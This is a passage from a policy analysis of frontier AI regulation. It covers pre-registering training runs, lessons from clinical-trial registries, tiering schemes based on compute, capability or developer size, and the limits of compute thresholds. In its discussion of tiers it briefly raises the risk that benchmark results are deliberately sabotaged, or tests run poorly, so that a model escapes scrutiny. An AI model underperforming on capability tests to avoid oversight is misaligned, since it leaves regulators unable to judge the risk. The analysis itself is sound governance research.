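Hadfield and colleagues would keep the filing confidential, and neither the model nor its data files would leave the developer. Belfield would weigh the commercial harm of publishing each item against the benefit to the public. Schools and job centres, for example, might want to know that a much more capable model is six months away.

Under the draft treaty, the international authority would share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments. The two governments may need this arrangement because they distrust each other, but an American company would be very unlikely to accept it in a domestic law.

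A national registry could publish a short entry and keep the rest secret. The entry might give the developer's name, the approximate size of the run and the names of the outside testers. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets from public requests, and officials who leak them can face criminal charges. These laws do not protect against hackers, so the registry should avoid collecting anything it can inspect at the developer's premises.

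### What an early filing adds

A developer that reports only after training can choose what to mention. If the model turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking, the developer can say it expected this. If outside testers had one week instead of the planned eight, the developer can leave the plan out of its report.

An early filing makes both of these harder, because it records the developer's predictions before anyone knows the results and makes any later change to them visible. Belfield suggests comparing the plan with what happened, first at the end of training and again at release. After several runs, the regulator would also know how well each developer predicts the results of its own models.

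### Evidence from clinical trials

The best evidence on whether pre-registration works comes from medicine. Researchers who test a drug usually measure many outcomes, and they could once pick the most flattering one after seeing the data. Those who register a trial in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American database, must name the main outcome when they register.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had been registered in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

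Registration coincided exactly with the change in period, so the comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to stand out, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that the use of placebos had hardly changed, so tougher comparison treatments don't explain the drop, but they decline to say that registration caused it.

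The study's most persuasive finding is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If those trials' researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Getting people to report their results has been harder. A 2007 law requires many American trials to post results within a year of collecting the main data, and regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials it covers. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Only 1,722 (41%) had reported on time, and 1,523 had not reported at all. The median time to report was 424 days, about two months over the limit.

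The FDA could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion, but they found no record of any fine. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and organisations with many trials did so far more often than those with few. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the developers are large companies. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% reporting on time.

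Compliance appears to be much higher when a sponsor needs something from the regulator. In *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. After the 2007 law, the share of trials registered rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with posted results rose from 10% to 100%. For high-risk heart devices, *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found that the share with posted results rose from 15% to 84%. These studies included only products that won approval, so their figures may overstate compliance, but they differ greatly from those of DeVito and colleagues. An AI registry would probably work better if a developer had to report on its last run before getting its next approval.

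Gatekeepers outside government have had less success enforcing registration. Many leading medical journals began refusing unregistered trials in the mid-2000s, but by 2015 only about 52% of published randomised trials were registered, up from 25% in 2005, according to *Registration of published randomized trials*. Researchers could publish in less strict journals, and a developer might similarly find less careful customers.

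Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the registered record with what is later published. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared database entries with articles in prominent journals for late-stage clinical trials and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials.

### Where the comparison breaks down

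Drug companies want their trials to find an effect, so registering a trial mainly stops them from exaggerating success. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, and it can get that result by testing badly. Naming the test in advance won't prevent this unless the filing also says how hard the testers will try to find those abilities.

Incentives can distort the forecast too. If a high forecast brings extra duties, developers will forecast low. If the regulator punishes wrong forecasts, they will give ranges so wide that no result could fall outside them. It would be better to punish developers for hiding unexpected results but not for wrong forecasts.

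Drug trials follow a fixed protocol as far as possible, whereas engineers adjust a training run as they learn from it. An AI registry would therefore receive many reports of harmless changes to the plan, which could make the important changes hard to notice.

Secrecy may be the most serious difference between the trial registry and an AI registry. DeVito and colleagues could expose the FDA's inaction because anyone can download the trial database, but a confidential AI registry would be closed to everyone outside the government. The law would need to give an independent auditor access, or at least require the regulator to publish how many filings were late, how many runs departed from their plans and how it responded.

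### A filing for a large run, and a change of plan

Suppose a developer plans a general-purpose model with one trillion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens of text and code. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × 10^12 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer adds 0.6 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, so it registers a run of 3 × 10^26. It will use 100,000 H100 chips at 40% of their peak rate:

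3 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 7.6 million seconds ≈ 88 days.

The regulator can check these numbers against each other. If the developer had declared that the same run would finish in 30 days on the same cluster, one of the figures would have to be wrong. A developer could still pass this check with false figures that are consistent with each other, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing regime independently verifies the computation that companies report.

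In the filing, the developer also predicts that the model will stay below the level at which the developer's own policy requires extra protection against hacking. Outside testers will have six weeks to test the model. If a monthly test shows that the model can break into a simulated company network unaided, the developer will pause the run and tell the regulator.

On day 50, the developer decides to add 0.45 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning, in which the model will practise finding and exploiting software flaws. The total rises to 3.45 × 10^26, 15% above the plan, and the run will take 13 days longer.

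Most existing rules would treat a change during training as minor. McKernon and colleagues would instead require a complete new submission when a model exceeds the largest in its registered family by 20% in size, computation or data. They would add a similar trigger for dangerous abilities but concede that reliable tests for them don't yet exist. The EU's threshold is one third of the original computation, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that it applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. The original developer can continue training as long as it likes without legally creating a new model. The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. Congress, defines a "substantial modification" as a change in how a model is deployed, so a change during training would not count.

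Scher and colleagues would ban this run because it is 300 times larger than their cap. For smaller runs, they propose that the authority approve a set of small modifications in advance and that the developer report each one as it makes it. The approved set would presumably exclude training a model to hack.

A rule based only on computation would miss what matters here. Lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) say they have seen fine-tuning quickly change a model's abilities with far less than a third of the original computation. In the example, the run grows by only 15%, but the developer's forecast about hacking no longer means much. A better rule would combine size with substance:

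| Change to the registered plan | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% more computation, repairs, restarts and other adjustments approved in advance | Record it and continue |
| 10% to 20% more computation, a different cluster, a new type of harmless data, or less time for testing | File an amendment before making the change |
| More than 20% more computation, training that undermines a forecast about a dangerous ability, or a weaker stopping condition | Make a new filing and wait for a response before making the change |

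The developer would have to submit a new filing for the hacking exercises. If the developer had used the same computation for more mathematics problems, an amendment would have been enough.

The developer can keep its expensive chips running while the regulator considers the new filing, because on day 50 it still has 38 days of registered training to complete. The regulator should measure every increase against the original filing. Otherwise the developer could enlarge the run by 75% through four successive increases of 15% without having to file again.

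The developer will be tempted to argue that its forecast still holds. The law could reduce such arguments by listing kinds of training that always require a new filing, such as practising attacks on computer systems or adding biological sequence data. Some harmless projects would also have to file again, since a model that learns to repair software flaws often has to practise finding them first.

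## How would runs and developers be sorted into tiers?

Proposals sort AI development into tiers by the size of the run, the measured abilities of the model, general properties such as its autonomy, or the size of the developer. Before training starts, an authority can establish how large the run and the developer are, but it must rely on forecasts for most of the other criteria. A workable scheme would therefore assign each run an initial tier based on its planned computation, give big developers ongoing duties regardless of what they train, and move a run to a stricter tier if tests showed the model had become dangerous. None of the main proposals does all three.

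### What an authority can know in advance

Developers can easily declare the size of a run in advance. Size is also the most common way for laws to define a frontier model, according to Third Way, a Washington think tank. But the figure depends on what developers have to count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include computation used to produce synthetic training data, or computation spent on a stretch of training that failed and had to be restarted.

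Aguirre would count nearly all the computation that went into a model. If a developer trained a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), the small model's total would include the large model's training. A start-up that spent 10^24 FLOP distilling a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to declare slightly more than 3 × 10^26. This closes a loophole, but the start-up may not know the figure if another company trained the large model and kept it secret. Aguirre proposes that every model output eventually carry a cryptographic record of the computation behind it.

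To judge a model's abilities, the authority has only the developer's forecast and the results of earlier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some abilities may be impossible to determine until training ends, or even later. Oxford Martin AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford University, recommends classifying systems at defined points throughout their life. A tier based on capability makes little sense without such repeated checks.

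A developer knows some of a system's properties from its design, such as whether it will train on all kinds of text or only on protein structures, and whether it will be taught to use tools and carry out long tasks. Other properties depend on what people do with the model later. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Biden's 2023 executive order defined the models it covered partly by whether someone could easily modify them to perform well at dangerous tasks. No developer could know that with confidence before training.

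Developer size is the easiest criterion to check, because an accountant can verify revenue and spending from the company's books before the run begins. However, these figures give no information about the run itself.

### Tiers based on computation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the simplest tiers. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and larger runs would be banned, with some exemptions. Approved runs could use only training methods on an official list.

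A lower cap of 10^23 would apply to post-training, which in this draft includes any further training of a model that predates the treaty. The cap is presumably lower because a developer who starts from a powerful model needs less computation to make it dangerous. But it applies to each run separately, so a developer could split a large project into several runs of 9 × 10^22. Inspectors could refuse these if they noticed the pattern, but they would have no chance to refuse a long series of runs just below 10^22. A cumulative limit for each model would therefore be safer.

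ControlAI's three licences, for training runs, data centres and applications, cover different activities rather than different levels of risk. An applicant for the training licence would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Data centre owners would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. The regulator would grant an application licence automatically unless the application made the underlying model significantly more capable.

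The threshold for data centres, 10^17 FLOP per second, is very low compared with the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The hundred or so H100s in the smallest licensed data centre, running at 40% of their peak rate, would take about eight years to complete a 10^25 FLOP run. ControlAI may want to stop developers from spreading a run across many small sites, but the regulator it proposes would have far more data centres than frontier model developers to supervise.

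### Tiers based on what the system can do

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), as quoted by TheZvi, sorts systems first by training compute and then by capability. A low-concern system has no abilities likely to pose major security risks, and the bill initially presumes this of any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. A system with a larger run starts as medium-concern, meaning it has a small chance of acquiring a dangerous ability. A high-concern system already has such an ability or is "at or very near the frontier of AI development".

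Developers would have no duties for low-concern systems. The registration and monthly tests described earlier would apply to medium-concern systems, and the four permits would apply to high-concern ones. The bill would give a new agency 12 months to define "extremely high-concern" systems and 30 months to write rules for deploying them. The agency would have to consider, among other things, whether the developer could prove mathematically that the system was under control and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. TheZvi expects that no system in this tier would meet either condition, so the rules would amount to a ban.

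A threshold defined relative to the frontier doesn't need updating, as a fixed number would, and a developer planning a record-breaking run knows which tier applies. But a model can fall behind the frontier within a year without becoming any safer. To keep it in the high-concern tier, officials would then have to show that it had a dangerous ability.

Tiers based on test results also give developers a reason to get poor results. The 2024 bill would make it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to escape scrutiny, and TheZvi thinks it should be a felony. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers won't look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under regulation. An authority could reduce this incentive by requiring the same tests of every registered run, whatever its tier.

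Aguirre sorts systems mainly by how many of three properties they have in a strong form: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | System | Duty before training |
|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get the authority's approval for a safety and security plan |
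| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until governments agree to lift the cap |

A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it performs many tasks it was not specifically trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so it would have needed no registration. Duties at deployment would also rise with the tier. An RT-2 system would need independent audits and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough), while an RT-3 system would also need a shutdown switch that nobody could remove.

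Sorting systems by how many properties they have puts some very different ones in the same tier. Aguirre treats MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and Atari games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Its developer would therefore have the same duty before training as the developer of a general-purpose reasoning model that lacked autonomy. The developer of a narrow system with expert knowledge of viruses would have no duty before training, although Aguirre suggests in a footnote that such a system should probably go into a higher tier.

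The boundary between RT-2 and RT-3 matters most because the requirement changes there from registration to approval. A developer could try to stay below it by claiming that people would closely supervise its model. The words "easily be made to" in the definition of autonomy guard well against this. Since the leading companies now train their general-purpose models to work as agents, most new frontier models would probably belong in RT-3.

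An earlier scheme from the Future of Life Institute (2023) listed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alongside descriptions of dangerous abilities. One described a system that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. Such a comparison at least gives testers something definite to measure.

### Tiers based on the developer

The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. Congress, has three classes of developer. A company is a frontier developer once it has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The two higher classes depend on the finances of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

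Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a risk framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report every three months on the risks of internal use. They could not lawfully develop a frontier model without filing a yearly statement naming their owners and contacts. This amounts to registering the developer, but the statement would include nothing about its training runs.

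Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. This is a much harder question than whether the company follows its own framework, which the yearly audit covers.

The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power, applying to all three classes, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

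Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer's size the main test of whether the law applies. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

Some dangers do not come from any particular model. A company might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice that a new employee is a saboteur. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, one might be a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker one has that knowledge. An official who examined each model separately might approve both.

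Regulating the company rather than each new model also avoids disputes about what counts as new, since developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on new abilities in anything it was training, storing or offering to users. It could send an extra report whenever it made a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially.

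They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise many financial firms as a whole, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators can concentrate on individual products, since a pill usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. A frontier developer does seem more like a bank in this respect, because it keeps changing its models and the safeguards around them.

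### The dangerous start-up

A rule based on the developer's size could miss a small or new company with a dangerous project. A large company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious.

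They have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. They concede that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models. They expect special rules for the largest developers to remain necessary even then, which is probably true, but such rules would not address the small developers.

Cost figures suggest that the gap already exists. MIRI, in a post explaining the limits in its draft treaty, puts the price of a run of 10^24 FLOP at around $1 million. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10^26 would cost about $300 million, so a company could pay for it three times in a year without spending $1 billion. MIRI also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After three years, the same ability would need only

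3 × 10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

at a cost of about $11 million, even if chips became no cheaper.

The FRONTIER Act has another gap because it counts a developer as large only if it has both high spending and substantial revenue. A company could raise $20 billion from investors, spend it all on training and stay in the lowest class as long as it sold almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion in its first year while intending to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would ignore revenue, but it would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

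Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a partial remedy. A law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, and regulate everything that developer does. For pre-registration, it would also have to cover developers planning such a run. The law could cover companies with either a large run or high spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act's higher classes require the run, the revenue and the spending together.

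### Below today's frontier or above it

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the training compute of some models that were already widely available when MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about 5 × 10^24. MIRI did not think the frontier models of the time were yet dangerous in the way that concerned it.

MIRI wants a low cap because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI system that could do AI research by itself. Researchers have found regular relationships between training computation and a model's accuracy at predicting text, but they can't use these to predict which practical abilities the model will have. The relationships may also not hold if training methods or data change. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown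 distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

MIRI also thought that existing models might be close to some dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. Training methods would also keep improving while governments negotiated. If the treaty took two years to take effect and the threefold yearly improvement continued, a run of 10^24 would achieve what once required 9 × 10^24. That is more than twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, so the cap is less severe than it looks. MIRI accepted that even this limit would be a gamble.

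Scher and colleagues defend limits below the current maximum by citing arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, which is good evidence that governments will sometimes give up what they already have. But it is harder to persuade a government that MIRI's cap is worth the sacrifice, because the 1922 governments understood what a battleship could do and the case for the cap depends on nobody knowing that about a larger model.

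People who prefer higher thresholds usually want to regulate only models that may bring new dangers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, California's SB 1047 used 10^26 to cover the generation after GPT-4. The governor vetoed that bill, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 was above any completed run in March 2025. He intends it to prevent runaway superintelligence and relies on his other tiers to control less powerful systems.

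A high threshold also lets a small regulator concentrate on a few companies and leaves most universities and start-ups alone. TheZvi, who supports strong regulation, considers 10^24 too low even for the registration duty in the 2024 bill and warns that going too far too fast would backfire. The political obstacles are considerable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around making developers publish safety frameworks, a far milder requirement than a cap.

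Officials will have to move the thresholds, wherever they are first set. The FRONTIER Act would let them raise its thresholds but never lower them, even though it requires them to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The 2024 model bill is biased toward tightening. Its agency would review the high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate, and TheZvi objects that it should also have to relax any that were no longer necessary. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. Domestic law could use a similar arrangement, with the legislature or a board confirming urgent changes in either direction.

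### The same run by two developers

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. It expects the model to be near the frontier, to match human experts in many fields and to work for hours without supervision. In one case the developer is a large firm with $60 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over the past three years. In the other it is a start-up with no revenue and $700 million from investors, of which it will spend about $300 million on the run.

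| Scheme | Large firm | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | High-concern: permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Same |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 bill | Independent audit and permit before deployment | Exempt |
| ControlAI | Training licence for the developer; compute licence for the data centre's owner | Same |
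| Aguirre | RT-3: approval of the safety and security plan before training | Same |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developer: framework, yearly audit and statement, assessment every six months | Frontier developer: report on release and incident reports |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Covered, with duties for lawmakers to choose | Not covered |

Every scheme that sorts only by the run or the system would put the start-up under the same controls as the large firm. This makes sense, because the finished model would be equally dangerous whichever company had it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the start-up could train the model and use it internally for years without publishing anything, and would have to report to the government only after a critical safety incident.

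The results are quite different if the large firm trains a specialised hacking model from scratch with only 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 2024 bill would presume that the model was low-concern. ControlAI would not require a training licence, although the model might break one of its bans. The FRONTIER Act regulates the firm, but most of its duties concern models above 10^26 operations, so they would not apply to this one. Scher and colleagues would require approval for the run. A law of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan describe could also cover the project, by requiring the firm to report dangerous new abilities in any of its models.

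The start-up would find a full licence application much harder to prepare than the large firm would. The authority could charge the start-up a lower fee and help it with testing, but should not accept weaker security, because its weights would be just as useful to a thief if stolen.

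## How well does training compute pick out the dangerous runs?

Training compute picks out the largest new models well, and these are the models most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. It is much worse at finding the smaller models that gain the same abilities a year or two later. A regulator can reasonably use it to decide which runs to examine first, but needs another way to find dangerous models below the threshold.

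### The case for a first filter

Compute is easy to estimate in advance and, as Heim and Koessler point out, hard to manipulate. A developer can make a model do badly on a particular test without making it less capable, but using less compute with the same training methods produces a weaker model.

A compute threshold also exempts almost everyone. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million in 2024, and for 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million. Epoch AI, a research group with a database of more than 3,700 AI models, identified 33 public models up to mid-2025 that had probably been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. A lower threshold would cover many more models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported at least 324 above 10^23 FLOP.

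Outsiders can't measure training compute nearly as well as the developer can. Epoch AI had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 models, and inferred the compute for many of the others from benchmark scores or the developer's resources. An authority would therefore need records from the developer or its cloud provider.

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to trigger notification, testing and temporary precautions, which the developer could drop if tests showed the model was harmless. They also argue that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. This is a much more modest use of compute thresholds than a licence that officials can refuse, let alone MIRI's cap.

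### How closely size tracks ability

The link between training compute and accuracy at predicting text is well established, but the links from accuracy to practical ability and from ability to risk are looser. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early GPT-3 models scored close to zero at arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped.

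Recent studies still find a close link between training compute and performance among the largest models. Mertens (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attributes 80% to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the length of the tasks a model could complete rose steadily with its training compute.

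Compute efficiency varies far more among smaller models. Mertens found that some of their developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. At that extreme, one developer could need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to match a model that another trained with 2 × 10^24, and a threshold of 10^26 would catch only the less efficient developer.

These studies measured performance on tests rather than danger, which also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Some specialised models may be dangerous even when they are small. Heim and Koessler note that biological design tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation that general-purpose models do, and that the quality of their data matters much more.

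The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it will quickly go out of date. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only has to decide which models deserve a closer look. Their reply works for a duty to notify, but it does little to defend a cap, which rules out runs by size alone, without a closer look.

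### Abilities gained outside the large run

Compute also predicts ability less well than it did when governments wrote the first thresholds, because developers now get more of their gains after pre-training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this would undermine laws based on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pre-training runs. For example, GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

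Caputo also suggested that pre-training might be reaching a limit for lack of data, citing an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models used about 15 trillion. That looks too pessimistic. xAI's Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs. But the legal problem arises if developers find other ways to make models more capable, whether or not pre-training has reached a limit.

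Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pre-training alone, but Heim has since changed his mind. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study he wrote with three colleagues for the European Commission, recommends counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters. The four researchers cite DeepSeek-R1, which used about 20% of its training computation after pre-training, and admit that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. The newer advice is clearly better, because a developer could otherwise move as much training as it liked into the uncounted stage.

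A rule that counts only training compute cannot capture the computation done when people use the model. A reasoning model can produce better answers by working for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses these methods, though these figures are illustrative. The paper also found that none of the threshold laws it examined imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. Heavy use requires many chips, so a rule about data centres could cover it. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model is one attempt to do this.

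Distillation is harder to deal with. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Partly because of techniques like this, the compute needed for a given ability soon falls. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a single consumer chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

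### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

Researchers call the fall in the computation needed for a given ability algorithmic progress, although better data contributes as well. Anson Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate in 2024 from 231 language models. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, which is slightly less than a threefold fall each year. If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today, then at a threefold yearly fall it will need

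10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, and

10^26 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in four.

Several later estimates are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5-fold. Others are much higher. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, now guesses about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16- to 60-fold in models from 2023 to 2025, and its author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

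| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Needed after two years | Needed after four years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | About 2 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^22 | 1 year |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^20 | About 9 months |

The higher rates would be a problem for MIRI's own treaty. If training efficiency rose 20-fold a year, a developer who kept to the cap of 10^24 FLOP could achieve after two years what now takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok-3.

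The estimates are shaky, however, because each trend depends on the handful of models whose developers have published their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the yearly fall directly from individual models and got results ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Its authors considered the method quite unreliable. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

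The lower right of the table is the least believable part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older and newer kinds of model at small scale and found that most of the gains came from a few changes that help large runs far more than small ones. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have brought only a 20-fold improvement, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies. The compute needed for an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP may therefore not keep falling at the same rate until a home computer is enough.

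This calculation should also leave out falling prices. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model to answer the questions, and it can fall because chips get cheaper, sellers compete or models need fewer operations per answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes by looking at open models, which many companies can offer, and then removing the effect of cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the results as a yearly fall of about 1.3-fold from hardware and about threefold from better methods. Even the threefold figure is for running a model, so it can't directly show how fast a training threshold becomes obsolete.

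Despite this uncertainty, a fixed threshold is still useful. The first model to reach a new ability usually needs a large run, and many later, cheaper models learn from it. A threshold near the frontier would give officials a chance to study the first model before others can match it at a tenth of the size. The table suggests they would have between nine months and two years.

### What goes into the total

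The law also has to say how to count operations. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and halving the length roughly doubles the speed. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, because a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If a rule counted operations on shorter numbers as much less, developers could build equally dangerous models under the threshold. A small adjustment, such as counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2 times an 8-bit one, would do less harm but hardly seems worth the trouble.

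More radical formats could cause real difficulty. An experimental method called BitNet replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual six operations per parameter per token might then shrink to 0.16, a figure they derive from energy use. The pre-training run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier sample filing would become

2.4 × 10^26 × 0.16 ÷ 6 = 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

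which is below even the EU's threshold. A safer rule would keep the factor of six unless the developer could show that the model was correspondingly weaker.

Erben and colleagues would also count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The second category includes generating examples from the model itself during training, such as games played against its own copies. Developers could leave out the details of minor items that together made up less than 20% of the total. They would estimate the total in two ways, from the chips and from the model's size, and report the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product). With estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, the reported figure would be about 1.08 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

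Aguirre's method, set out in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, goes much further back, through the chain of earlier models and their data to a point where a person made a significant change. Both methods leave out abandoned experiments, but Aguirre's does so only if a human chose to discard them.

The two methods differ most on distillation. Suppose that a large model with one trillion active parameters took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer uses it to train a small model with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens. The small model's own training takes

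6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the large model also scores every token as a guide for the small one, at about two operations per parameter, that adds

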